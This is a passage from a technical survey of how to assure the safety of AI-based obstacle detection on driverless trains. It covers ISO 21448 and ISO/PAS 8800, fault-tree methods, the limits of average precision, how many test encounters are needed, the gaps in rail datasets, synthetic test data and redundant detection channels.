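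Then they look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. One method that ISO names for this is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) applies to an autonomous road vehicle. The analyst treats the system as a set of control loops and asks when each command would be dangerous if missing, wrong or badly timed. The command "brake", for example, is dangerous if it comes too late. Working backwards, the analyst finds that this can happen without any component breaking, because the command depends on a confidence score, the score depends on contrast, and contrast disappears when dark clothes are seen against a dark background in weak light.

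If the response to the triggering condition is unacceptable, the developers must change something. ISO's main options are to modify the system, restrict the function or hand over control:

- The developers could add training images of people in dark clothes at dusk, or a thermal camera.
- They could make the train run more slowly at dusk. A detector that finds the man at 150 m is good enough for a train at about 47 km/h. At that speed, 10 km take just under 13 minutes instead of seven and a half.
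- A car can return control to its driver. A GoA4 train has none on board, and a remote operator who takes over when the man is 150 m away is too late.

Suppose the developers choose the thermal camera. They update the specification and test the known scenario, with heated dummies in dark clothes in front of the hedge. They then evaluate unknown scenarios, for example by running the train on the line for months in all the conditions the ODD allows. On a hot evening they might find that the ballast is as warm as a human body and the thermal image no longer shows the dummy. Warm ballast is then a new triggering condition, introduced by the thermal camera, and the developers go back to the analysis.

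The last two steps in ISO's procedure are deciding whether to release the system and observing it in service. Observation matters even if the software never changes, because the track's surroundings can change, for example when a landowner plants a hedge.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* also calls for an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly takes the vehicle outside its ODD. The procedure above reduces the number of unforeseen events, but does not by itself make the train respond safely when one occurs.

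### ISO/PAS 8800 and artificial intelligence

ISO 21448 covers any function that depends on complex sensors and algorithms, whether or not it has learned from data. It therefore does not specify how developers should handle training. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) on AI in road vehicles. A PAS needs less agreement than a full standard.

Thomas and Conrad describe it as a complement to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers three ways in which an AI element can make a vehicle behave dangerously: random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", meaning outputs that are not good enough although nothing has failed. The box with a confidence of 0.3 is an output insufficiency. Developers then build an argument that the element is safe, with evidence from four phases that Zeller and Schnitzer list:

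1. Selecting the type of AI and designing the system
2. Specifying and collecting data for training and testing
3. Analysing the safety of the AI
4. Verifying and validating it

In the second phase, the developers would have to decide how many images they need of people in dark clothes at dusk, 400 m away. ISO/PAS 8800 does not give a number. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it does not specify the AI safety requirements that a developer must fulfil. Two companies could therefore both follow it and build quite different detectors, one using 50 such images and the other 5,000, and each could argue that its number is enough. The omission is understandable because no figure could be right for every vehicle, but it leaves the hardest judgement to the developer and the assessor.

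*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a perception system in a car with driver assistance. The AI components in this example are rated "quality managed" (QM), which means that the functional safety analysis found no need for a safety integrity level, but they can still create safety risks. This is relevant to trains because Thomas and Conrad compare QM with Basic Integrity, the level they expect a learned component to reach with careful work. A low rating is not a reason to skip analyzing what the network fails to detect.

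ISO is already working on successors. A list of new work items from ISO (2026) includes February proposals to split the document into definitions and concepts (Part 1) and general requirements (Part 2). In June, work started on a technical report described in DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Metrics would make the two companies' detectors easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide what score is good enough.

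### What carries over from cars to trains

The vocabulary and the order of the steps used for cars apply to trains almost unchanged. However, a train developer cannot simply reuse the list of insufficiencies from a car project, because much of what the steps produce for cars does not apply to trains.

A detector that works correctly can still be unsafe on a train, mainly because trains need more distance to stop. A car with a braking distance of 70 m can stop comfortably for a person its detector finds at 150 m, but the same detector is insufficient on a train at 80 km/h. Evidence from cars is therefore of little use for trains unless it includes the detection distance. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) reports a small test of YOLOv11, a current detector, which was trained on the OSDaR23 railway images and tried on photographs of green signals taken from 400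 m away on British main lines. At 125 mph, a train covers 400 m in about seven seconds, which is within the four to eight seconds that British drivers should have to see a signal. The program ran correctly but produced no valid detection. OSDaR23 was never meant for distant signals, so the result cannot be generalized to all railway detectors.

The analysis is shorter for trains than for cars because trains cannot steer. ISO 21448 has a separate part on insufficiencies in planning algorithms, which cars need because a car might swerve into a cyclist to avoid a pedestrian. A train can only brake or sound its horn. But late detection is more often fatal on rails, because a car may still be able to steer around the person.

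Knowing the route should help more than anything else. Engineers can walk the line, photograph every hedge and bridge at dusk, and test the detector against each of these backgrounds. Railways already prepare human drivers in a similar way. Two union safety officers interviewed for *Insights from Railway Professionals* said that before driving a new route, a driver spends weeks and sometimes months riding in the cab and must pass an exam. *Milestone Determination* recommends analysing safety route by route for the same reason. It also cites an earlier objection that this approach does not scale, since each new line needs its own analysis, and answers that rail automation has to be specific to the route anyway. Analysing each route seems reasonable for a regional line with a few identical trains, but is less attractive for a freight locomotive that may run anywhere in Europe. A survey also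 leaves fewer unknowns in the scenery, but it cannot show which people, animals or objects will be on the line.

Under Regulation 402/2013, the company must justify the risk of missing a person in dark clothes, even if the system has no fault. ISO 21448 is a standard for road vehicles, so it can hardly serve as a code of practice for rail, and following it does not by itself make the risk acceptable. The company can use the results in an explicit risk estimation, but that would require numbers, which the methods for fault-free hazards are weakest at producing.

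### Fault trees with deficiencies

Zeller has extended the fault tree to cover hazards that arise without a fault. An ordinary fault tree starts from an accident or dangerous event and works down to the combinations of component faults that could cause it. The smallest combinations that can cause the event are called minimal cut sets. In a component fault tree, each part of the system has its own tree, and the trees connect where the parts exchange signals. Different experts can then write the trees for the camera and the brakes, and reuse them in other projects.

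Zeller adds a new kind of cause, the "deficiency", which combines an insufficiency with its triggering condition. The result is a component fault and deficiency tree. Its use is easy to see on the train with a camera and a thermal camera, which fails to brake only if both miss the man:

| Why the camera channel misses him | Why the thermal channel misses him | Found by an ordinary fault tree? |
|---|---|---|
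| Fault | Fault | Yes |
| Fault | Warm ballast | No |
| Dark clothes at dusk | Fault | No |
| Dark clothes at dusk | Warm ballast | No |

The bottom row is the most worrying because dusk and warm ballast can occur together on a summer evening without any fault, whereas two simultaneous faults are very rare.

Zeller tried the method on the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle. The rover measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a camera and a YOLO network, merges the results and brakes automatically. He considered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, and modelled every component from the actuators back to the sensors. The minimal cut sets showed where a safety measure was missing. Zeller concludes that the method is feasible and that it helped to combine faults and insufficiencies in one model that both the system's designers and the safety experts could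 use.

This is decent evidence for the notation, but it doesn't show that any railway detector is safe. The toy operates at close range, so it doesn't face anything like the problem of detecting a person 8 pixels wide. The analysis also relied on experts to think of each deficiency, so it organises area 2 but covers area 3 only as far as the experts could imagine it. Zeller himself doubts that an insufficiency and its trigger should always be merged into one item. If several sensors have different weaknesses but share the trigger "dusk", it would be better to draw dusk once and connect it to all of them.

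The largest gap is that the tree has no numbers. Engineers can look up how often a type of relay fails, but Zeller knows of no approach for quantifying a deficiency. Quantifying the case of the man in dark clothes would require the frequency of such encounters and the probability of a miss in each, and both are uncertain. Zeller suggests Bayesian networks, which calculate with linked probabilities. In *A Safety Analysis Method Based on STPA-FBN for Train Active Perception Systems*, Rui, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use one for trains in degraded operation. They find dangerous commands and their causes with STPA, then link the causes in the network. Because data are scarce, they derive the probabilities from expert judgements, using fuzzy logic to turn phrases such as "fairly likely" into numbers. The results may be good enough to rank the causes and so decide what to fix first. They would be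 hard to defend as proof that a 1% limit is met, since the experts have seen no more of these encounters than anyone else.

### SACRED and the trouble with averages

Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) argue in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that railway safety analysis reflects the ways existing technology fails, while people who evaluate automation mostly look at average performance. Average performance can be high even if the function consistently performs poorly in a rare class of situations.

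A detector that misses 1% of people at random has the same average miss rate as one that misses everyone in dark clothes at dusk and no one else, if such people make up 1% of encounters. But a person in dark clothes at dusk has a 1% chance of being missed by the first detector, while the second will miss them every time. The second detector's misses also have a cause that engineers could find and remove if they knew to look for it, but the average miss rate doesn't show that it exists.

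Hunter and colleagues' answer is SACRED, short for Safe Autonomy of Complex Railway Environments within a Digital Space. They developed it with support from Siemens Mobility for a proposed GoA4 light-rail system in Berlin, and it has seven steps:

1. Turn the idea into a defined scenario and a model of the operating environment.
2. Identify hazards in that environment and from earlier systems.
3. Check them against the experience of drivers or past incident reports.
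4. Rank them again in the light of what this reveals.
5. Plan the response to critical hazards, including those the system fails to detect.
6. Compare the system with the technology that exists.
7. Write down the conditions under which it can run safely.

In the second step, the analyst labels each hazard as "physical" or "digital". The man on the track would be a physical hazard, and the computer's poor representation of him would be a digital one. The distinction fits fault-free hazards well because it makes the analyst consider the scene and the system's representation of it separately. Hunter and colleagues leave the details to later work.

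SACRED has produced no figures on obstacle detection because the Berlin system is hypothetical and could not be tested. The claim that these seven steps would uncover the rare situations still needs to be tested, but the objection to averages doesn't depend on such tests.

Two later studies add detail to parts of the method. The interviews in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, with eight people recruited through the British train drivers' union ASLEF, correspond to the third step. Two interviewees who had worked on new lines said they assured safety by following guidelines from earlier routes, which the industry updates after incidents. This works well for embankments and platforms, but a learned detector has no earlier routes to draw on, and the analysis should identify hazards before they cause incidents.

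*Milestone Determination* tests the idea that context matters, but for driving rather than obstacle detection. In 25 simulated runs on a line to Newcastle, a simple statistical model predicted the next power or brake command. Its accuracy while cruising rose from 65–75% to about 80% when a railway professional adjusted the weight of each input to suit the situation, such as cruising or braking. Adding the previous commands as inputs raised it to about 90%.

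The weak point may be the model of the environment in the first step. Analysts list "rain" and "darkness" as separate requirements, so the model misses combinations of conditions, as the ODD taxonomy does. The detector could do well in separate tests for dusk, dark clothes and a hedge, and still miss a man when all three occur together.

### Rail standards in 2026

No rail standard on intended functionality seems to exist or to be in preparation. In February 2025, safe.trAIn (2025) named the lack of any safety standard for AI-based perception in rail as one of its challenges. The project's final report, by Meller and colleagues, adds that there are no rules for assessing such systems.

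The documents published since, or still in preparation, deal with neighbouring subjects. According to VDE's *Putting safe AI on the rails* (2025), the two German specifications that came out of safe.trAIn cover terminology and the description of ODDs. CENELEC's draft amendment to EN 50716 is mainly guidance on AI tools for software engineers. ISO's *Principle for operational rules for automated driving mode application on mainline*, a technical report still being drafted, covers how automation changes operating rules. BSI's page *Railway Electrotechnical Applications* lists one item in progress for the British committee responsible for AI in railways, and it concerns cybersecurity.

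ISO 21448 is under revision. A working draft of the second edition reached the study stage on 3 July 2026, and ISO still limits its scope to road vehicles.

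## Test evidence for the trained detector

No rail standard covers cases where a detector misses an obstacle even though nothing has malfunctioned, so a developer has to show mainly by testing that a trained detector finds people reliably enough. Research papers usually report average precision, which doesn't measure the probability that the detector will miss a person as the train approaches. Estimating that probability takes hundreds or thousands of separate encounters with obstacles, more than the public rail data sets contain.

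### What average precision measures

To calculate average precision, a tester checks which boxes reach the minimum overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) with a label, often 0.5. The tester then sorts all boxes by confidence and lowers the confidence threshold in steps, recording the recall and the precision (the share of boxes that are correct) at each one.

Suppose the test images show four people and the detector produces four boxes:

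| Confidence | Box | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Correct | 25% | 100% |
| 0.8 | Correct | 50% | 100% |
| 0.6 | False alarm | 50% | 67% |
| 0.4 | Correct | 75% | 75% |

The detector never finds the fourth person. For each level of recall, the tester takes the best precision at that level or higher, and averages these values. The four quarters of recall get 100%, 100%, 75% and 0%, so the average precision is about 69%.

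A detector on a train has to run with one fixed threshold. At 0.5 this detector misses two of the four people, and at 0.3 it misses one. Neither miss rate can be worked out from the 69%, which also depends on the false alarm.

The overlap rule also distorts the test results. At 400 m a person is about 8 pixels wide in the camera image assumed earlier. If the detector draws a box of the right size 3 pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 5/11, or 0.45. The tester records both a miss and a false alarm, although the box is only 16 cm off and the train would have braked correctly.

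Average precision can also make a detector look too good, because large, nearby people are easy to find. Bätz and colleagues therefore report results at three levels of difficulty. The easy level includes only objects that fill at least 2,500 pixels and are less than 25% hidden. The moderate level includes objects that fill at least 900 pixels and are up to 75% hidden, and the hard level includes everything. Their best detector scored 39.6 out of 100 on the easy level, 30.4 on the moderate level and 20.8 on the hard level, averaged over seven classes and over minimum overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95.

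With the camera assumed earlier, a standing adult covers fewer than 2,500 pixels beyond about 125 m and fewer than 900 beyond about 210 m. A train at 80 km/h needs 400 m to stop, and a person that far away counts only at the hard level.

A test that suits trains would instead fix the threshold, count late detections as misses and give separate results for each type of obstacle, such as adults, children and vehicles. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by reporting distances. In a Dutch shunting yard, in good daylight, the system detected people at about 50 to 70 m, and trains and buffer stops at 70 to 90 m. The remaining misses were mainly in distant or crowded scenes. With the brake values used earlier, a train travelling at about 25 to 30 km/h could stop within 50 to 70 m. An assessor can derive a speed limit from such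 a detection range, but would also need a count of the people the system failed to detect to calculate the probability of a miss.

### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose that a detector misses each person with probability p and that the encounters are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The probability of n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss probability of p or more with 95% confidence, the tester chooses n so that a detector this bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

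(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table's last column shows how long the illustrative fleet of 200 regional trains, which meets 200 people a year, would take to collect the encounters in normal service.

| Miss probability to rule out | Encounters needed, with no miss | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1.5 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 15 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 150 years |

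The number of encounters required without a miss is roughly 3/p, where p is the limit on the miss rate, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many encounters. For a 1% limit, a single miss raises the requirement from 299 encounters to 473.

A detector that only just meets the limit will probably fail the test. A detector that misses 0.5% of people, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. At 0.1%, the chance is still only 74%. Developers therefore need a detector that performs much better than the limit requires, or a longer test that tolerates a few misses.

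Developers might also be tempted to retrain the network after a failed test and try again. If ten successive versions each missed 1% of people, and each faced a fresh set of 299 encounters, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. Reusing the same encounters is worse, because the developers gradually adapt the network to them. The tester should fix the number of attempts in advance and keep the test data away from the developers. Bätz and colleagues restrict access to their test data by not publishing the labels of the images.

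The bound also holds only for the conditions in the sample. If the team stages all 299 encounters by day, a detector that misses everyone in the dark can pass. The team must either sample encounters at random from those the train will meet or test each set of conditions separately. Separate testing is infeasible for a broad operational design domain, which has thousands of such sets. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, likewise conclude that a conservative approach would need an impractically high number of test samples.

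### Why video frames add so little

A camera that takes ten images a second produces 299 images in half a minute, but these are not 299 encounters. As with the man in dark clothes, a miss in one image makes a miss in the next very likely. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations a group of m related ones is worth with the formula

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the results for two images of the same person. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With ρ = 0.9, 100 images are worth 1.1 independent ones. Even with ρ = 0.5 they are worth only 2. The cautious choice is to count each encounter once, however long the video. Two people on the same platform are not fully independent either, since they share the light and the background.

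Image counts can be misleading. Bätz and colleagues point out that FRSign, a French collection of signal images, has 105,352 images but a much smaller effective size because so many are nearly identical, so they picked their own images by hand.

### The public data sets

RailSem19 is the most varied of the public datasets, with images from 530 videos filmed from the driver's position in 38 countries. But Bätz and colleagues found that, apart from the rails, it has boxes and outlines for only a few objects per image. A tester cannot reliably count the objects a detector misses if most objects have no label.

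OSDaR23, the Hamburg data set from 2023, has far more complete labels and many more sensors, but covers very little track. According to Bätz and colleagues, the vehicle travelled about 426 m across all the recordings. The set has 73,421 labels for persons and 14 for motorcycles. Its labelling rules include a wheelchair class, but the counts Tagiew and colleagues published include no wheelchairs. OSDaR26 was recorded with similar equipment and is about ten times as large.

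The third set, *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025), focuses on people in danger. It shows amateur actors filmed on a test track in Görlitz on a single day in April 2024. The actors included children, elderly people and one person in a kangaroo costume, and some lay on the rails. For safety, the train always moved away from them, so the recordings cannot be used to test a system that tracks a person as the train approaches. The camera had an 85.7-degree view across only 1,920 pixels. An adult would be roughly 4 by 18 pixels at 100 m and 1 by 4 pixels at 400 m, so the set is of little use for testing long-range detection.

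Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, added a small dataset from its R2DATO project in June 2026. *Release of the Open-Data-Set* (Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a prototype. The dataset combines eight real scenes from Germany and France with four simulated obstacles.

| Data set | Size | Sensors | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 (2019) | 8,500 images | Colour camera | Few labelled objects per image |
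| OSDaR23 (2023) | 1,534 moments in 45 sequences | Nine cameras, six lidars, radar | Hamburg only, about 154 seconds |
| RailGoerl24 (2025) | 12,205 images in 61 sequences | Colour camera | One site, no night scenes |
| OSDaR26 (2026) | 15,646 moments in 77 sequences | Similar to OSDaR23 | About 29 minutes |
| RAIL-BENCH (2026) | 2,500 selected images for objects and rails | Colour cameras | No lidar or radar |
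| R2DATO (2026) | Eight real scenes, four simulated | Cameras, some lidar | Different labelling rules in each country |

Diotallevi and colleagues' larger DB InfraGO dataset has 263 sequences but is available only on request. If a tester counts each sequence as one encounter, even this dataset falls short of 299 encounters, and many of its sequences show no one on the track.

### Label errors and leakage

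A test is only as reliable as its labels. Schnitzer and colleagues developed label checks for a track-detection network, using the driverless train of the safe.trAIn project as their case. They worry more about systematic labelling errors than random ones, which networks tolerate fairly well. For example, one annotator may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track bed.

The labelling process requires written rules, annotators who have passed a test on them, and a human check of a fixed share of the labels. Software also flags suspicious labels for correction or removal. The proposed way to measure the effect of label errors is to train the same network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately wrong ones, and compare the results on accurately labelled test images. A team of experts would decide how large a difference is acceptable.

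Random checks of the labels cover few examples of rare objects. DB InfraGO reviewed about 5% of its data, which on average would include only 11 of the 225 wheelchair labels. Distant objects can also be missed, because the annotators first marked objects in the lidar point clouds. A person beyond the lidar's range produces no points to mark and is labeled only if someone later notices them in the camera image.

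Missing labels in test data favour the worse detector, because finding an unlabelled person counts as a false alarm and overlooking one carries no penalty. Bätz and colleagues left the pedestrian data set RAWPED out of their comparison because its labels were systematically incomplete in all 135 scenes.

Leakage means that information from the test data has reached the training data. The network can then do well by remembering a place instead of recognising people. The split that Tagiew and colleagues suggest for OSDaR23 carries this risk because it puts two recordings from Altona station in the training set and a third in the test set, and divides four recordings of a staged fire similarly. Bätz and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting their images geographically, so that no place appears in both sets. But some of their images come from OSDaR23 and OSDaR26, so a developer who has trained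 on either should check for shared scenes before using their benchmark.

### What recent detectors achieve

R2DATO offers a rare test on recordings new to the detector. In *Development of Data-Factory toolchain and perform ML/AI model training*, Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues (2025) started with Faster R-CNN, an established detector trained on everyday photographs. They trained one copy further on OSDaR23 and another on RailGoerl24. In a 2026 update, they tested all three on 480 new German images. The scores are average precision out of 100, and a dash means the summary of results gives no figure.

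| Detector | Person | Train | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs only | 34.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Further trained on OSDaR23 | 28.1 | 2.7 | – |
| Further trained on RailGoerl24 | 35.6 | – | 0.0 |

Training on OSDaR23 made the detector worse at finding people. Neumaier and colleagues emphasise that only the version trained on OSDaR23 detected any trains, but its score of 2.7 is close to zero. They suggest that the trains in the new images look different from those in OSDaR23. The bicycle scores mean very little because the test images contained only two instances.

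Bätz and colleagues found the opposite for detecting people, where scores rose after training on railway images. They selected 1,500 varied training images from many places, whereas OSDaR23 consists of short recordings from one city. That may explain the difference, although nobody has tested it. Chance may also contribute, because the 480 images come from four recordings with 93 different people.

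Even in the better results of Bätz and colleagues, detection was poor for some kinds of obstacle. Their best detector scored 45.5 for road vehicles and 15.3 for bicycles, at a minimum overlap of 0.5. The bicycle score of a second detector, YOLO11, fell from 6.9 to 4.4 after railway training. A regional train must expect obstacles such as a cyclist who has fallen on a level crossing, and a good score for persons would make up for the weakness on bicycles only if the detector also recognised the rider.

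### Weather, confidence scores and explanations

To test robustness, Schnitzer and colleagues start from the operational design domain and list what could degrade the image, such as sensor noise, poor light, bad weather, dust or drops on the lens, and partly hidden objects. Real images of these conditions are scarce, so they alter existing ones, for instance by changing the brightness and contrast. The network must reach a minimum score under every condition. They also look for harmful conditions missing from the list. They leave out deliberate attacks on the network because the project's risk analysis considered them very unlikely.

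Altered images only approximate the real condition. For example, darkening a daytime photograph does not add the glare of headlights on wet rails. The R2DATO set includes real raindrops on the lens and reflections from wet surfaces, but these are in the French scenes, which Neumaier and colleagues left out of the detector test because the labels followed different rules.

An assessor also has to trust that the developer did not choose test data to suit the detector. One part of safe.trAIn, described in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)*, produced SafAIre, a web platform for this kind of check. Developers upload a network, and the platform tests it with standard data and simulated faults, then generates a tamper-proof report.

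A detector is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its boxes are correct, so that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. If only 600 of 1,000 such boxes are correct, the detector is overconfident, and a braking rule that relies on the scores will cause more false stops than planned. Developers can correct the scores with held-out images. A related method, conformal prediction, enlarges the boxes by a margin measured on held-out images so that a chosen share of them fully enclose the object. Both corrections assume that conditions in service resemble those in the held-out images, and neither helps when the detector produces no box for a person.

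Developers use explanation methods to find out whether a network gives the right answer for the wrong reason. A common method colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the result. Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues left the actors' faces unblurred because a network trained only on people with blurred faces may learn to look for the blur, which no real person on a track has. The faces in OSDaR23 are blurred, so a developer who trains on it has reason to check for this. If the coloured areas cluster on the faces, the developer knows what to fix, but cannot calculate from them how many people the detector would miss.

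### Staged and simulated obstacles

Testers can stage encounters with dummies, using real light, track and sensors, because they cannot put a child in front of a moving train and waiting for real encounters takes too long. At 20 staged encounters a day, a team would need 15 days to complete 299, but more than four years to complete 29,956. Dummies and volunteers also behave more predictably than people who do not expect a train.

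The cheapest substitute for images of real obstacles is to paste obstacles into real photographs. *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* (2023) describes a test set of 7,142 images made this way because no public images of real obstacles on railways existed at the time. The researchers placed objects from a public collection in RailSem19 scenes. They smoothed the edges, matched the brightness and added blur and noise, since a network might otherwise detect the signs of editing instead of the object. Two years later, the *SynRailObs* team still knew of no railway data set made for obstacle detection, and they combined frames from web videos with cut-out objects.

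A more elaborate method inserts three-dimensional models into recordings from several sensors. *OSDaR-AR* (2026) adds a person, a rock, a fallen tree, a cow, a horse and an Indian elephant to the camera images and lidar data of three OSDaR23 recordings. The 1,800 resulting frames contain only 18 combinations of object and recording, and only three backgrounds. All three recordings are in OSDaR23's suggested training set, so a developer who followed that split and then tested on the virtual obstacles would be using backgrounds the network had been trained on.

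The whole scene can also be simulated. The simulation described in Europe's Rail's *Perform simulation with initial implementation of the Data Factory* (2025) supplied the artificial part of the R2DATO dataset. Its engineers recreated a section of the Hamburg S-Bahn and placed a van, a trolley, a rock and pallets on the track, in 30-second runs. According to Neumaier, Köppel and colleagues, the engineers used only stationary obstacles and reduced the quality of the sensor data to keep the computing load manageable. None of the four scenarios has a person as the obstacle.

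Such images are useful only if a detector behaves with them as it would with real ones. Schnitzer and colleagues propose two measurements of the difference. The first compares scores:

|score on real images − score on synthetic images| ≤ ε

where experts choose the limit ε in advance. The two sets of images must otherwise be alike, with the same shares of weather, objects and so on. The second measurement looks inside the network. The tester records how strongly the neurons in certain layers respond to real and to synthetic images, and checks whether the two distributions are close enough.

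Similar scores on real and synthetic images do not prove that the two sets are equivalent. A detector might miss 5% of people in both, but miss people in dark clothes in the real images and people behind posts in the synthetic ones. Comparing neuron responses to the two sets may reveal such a difference, but nobody has established how similar the responses must be before results on synthetic images can count as evidence of how the detector performs on real ones.

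Developers simulate an event because they have few or no real images of it. They can therefore measure the difference between simulated and real images only for ordinary scenes, and must assume that it is just as small for dangerous ones. There is no accepted proof of this assumption, and Zeller and Schnitzer report that safe.trAIn could not provide one either. Simulation is still valuable for finding weaknesses. If a detector misses a simulated van, developers can stage the same scene with a real van to check whether the detector misses it too.

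### Generating test cases

With so many possible scenes, a team needs a systematic way to choose which ones to test. Roßbach and colleagues proposed a method in *Evaluating AI-based components in autonomous railway systems* (2024), which Zeller and Schnitzer outline in four parts:

1. Specify the operational design domain and an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the things in it and how they relate.
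2. Generate test cases.
3. Evaluate the AI component.
4. Monitor the component while it is running.

Suppose the ontology contains people, clothing, weather and places, and specifies that a person can stand or lie on a track but not on an overhead wire. A program can then combine the entries into scenes such as "child lying on a curved track in light rain" and leave out the impossible ones. For each scene, the team looks for matching images, stages it or simulates it. An assessor can trace every test to an entry in the operational design domain, which isn't possible with images that someone happened to record.

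The number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test them all. The broad domain in the earlier example had 86,400 cells. Pairwise testing, a technique from software engineering, requires only that every pair of values from different attributes appear in at least one test. The two attributes with the most classes have six each, so this takes at least 36 tests. But a pairwise set may miss combinations of three values, such as the earlier one of dark clothes, dusk and a hedge. Covering every such combination would take at least 180 tests.

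Generated cases are also not a random sample of real encounters. If a detector passes all 180, the team has searched systematically for weaknesses, but it cannot put 180 into the formula for n and claim a miss probability below 1.7%. To make that claim, it would need to know how often each scene occurs on the line. A further reservation, from Zeller and Schnitzer, is that it remains unclear whether a safety case built on this method would be complete.

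## Redundant channels and run-time monitoring

Testing can support a modest claim about a trained detector, such as a miss rate below 1%, but it can hardly support the far lower rates that SIL 3 may require. Engineers compensate for weak components by adding others, so that a train hits someone only if several fail in the same encounter. For an obstacle detector, these can be more sensors, a second network, a conventional program, a map of the line or a monitor for the network. The benefit depends on how often the components fail together, which is much harder to measure than how often each one fails.

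### Voting between channels

A channel is a sensor together with the program that interprets its data. Suppose that a train has three channels. Each misses 1% of people and raises a false alarm on 1% of the clear stretches of track, and their errors are independent. A voter, which is a small conventional program, combines their answers. Its rule determines which errors remain:

| Channels that must report an obstacle before the train brakes | People missed | Clear stretches with a false alarm |
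|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| At least two | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

Safety engineers tend to prefer the rule in the top row, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a collision. The drawback for the operator is that the false alarms of all channels add up. Six channels that each caused a false stop every 28 hours, the rate in the earlier calculation, would together stop the train about every 4.7 hours.

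Redundant channels have to differ in their sensors, algorithms or training data. Three copies of the same camera and network would add almost nothing, because they would miss the same people. Braakman and colleagues planned to equip their Dutch test train with stereo and thermal cameras, a lidar, and both learned and classical algorithms. But only the stereo camera and its network were active in the moving tests, because the lidar unit had reliability problems and the team did not want less-tested software to distract from the rest of the trial. In tests at standstill, a lidar program that grouped laser points without deep learning looked promising as an alternative detector.

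A second network can also learn a different task. The one in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* learns what a normal railway looks like and treats anything that doesn't belong as a potential obstacle. It might catch an e-scooter that a detector trained on people, trains and cars misses. But it also works on camera images, so darkness affects both networks.

### Conventional checks on a learned detector

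In a study for the International Union of Railways, the software company CLEARSY limited the network to proposing, from camera images, that the track is clear (*How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?*, 2026). A separate conventional controller then checks the proposal against rules on the gauge and curvature of the track and on whether the rails run parallel. Safety depends on the controller alone, so nobody has to justify the inner workings of the network. CLEARSY built a proof of concept with U-Net, a network that assigns a class to every pixel.

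This design is attractive for approval because developers can build the controller under the existing software standard. But the controller has to reject every wrong proposal. Geometric rules should be good at catching cases where the network has followed the wrong rail. If a person stands between the rails without hiding them, the rails are still parallel and the right distance apart, so these rules alone would accept the proposal. To rule out people, the controller needs its own evidence that the space is empty, such as the lidar check of the clearance gauge. With a lidar range of 250 m, this check would support a speed of about 60 km/h. A faster train would depend on the camera network beyond that range, where the controller has no data.

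A digital map adds information that does not depend on light or weather. The Dutch system can compare the buffer stops it detects with their positions on the map. A developer could also use the map to test visibility. If a signal post should be 300 m ahead and the detector cannot find it, the detector would probably not find a person there either. Using the map to discard detections is riskier, because a small position error could make the software mistake a person for a nearby post.

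A conventional safety platform then decides what the train does and brings it to a safe state, normally a standstill. In the Dutch system, the perception software must deliver a result every 100 milliseconds. If a cycle passes without new sensor data or a result, the software reports a failure, and the decision module requests full service braking, the strongest braking short of an emergency stop. If the decision module loses its connection to the perception or positioning software, the train makes an emergency stop. The module also treats objects as closer than measured, and keeps an obstacle in memory for a while after the detector loses it, so that the train does not set off too early.

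These measures work well against missing data. But a network that misses a man in dark clothes still outputs "no obstacle" on time, and the platform cannot distinguish that from the correct output for a clear track.

The conventional parts also need scrutiny. The European specification assumes that the module that drives the train needs only Basic Integrity, which keeps it compatible with GoA2, where a driver is still watching. Europe's Rail could not conclude in its safety analysis that this level is suitable. For the analysis, Europe's Rail also assumed that existing barriers such as train protection are fully independent of the new automation.

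### A hazard rate for six channels

Gleirscher and colleagues calculated how safe redundancy can make a driverless freight train that runs at up to 120 km/h and detects obstacles only with cameras. They used the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The basic module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. Its voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If the channels give different distances, the voter uses the shorter one. If they disagree for long, it also reports a fault. Gleirscher and colleagues call this a two-out-of-two arrangement, because both channels must agree before the train may treat the track as clear.

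Gleirscher and colleagues begin with a fault tree for a missed obstacle. In one branch, the channels contradict each other and the voter handles this wrongly. In the other, both channels fail at once, through their sensors or their recognition software. They assume that the developers build all the ordinary software to SIL 4, so that no design mistakes remain in it. The remaining causes are hardware faults and obstacles that the recognition software misses.

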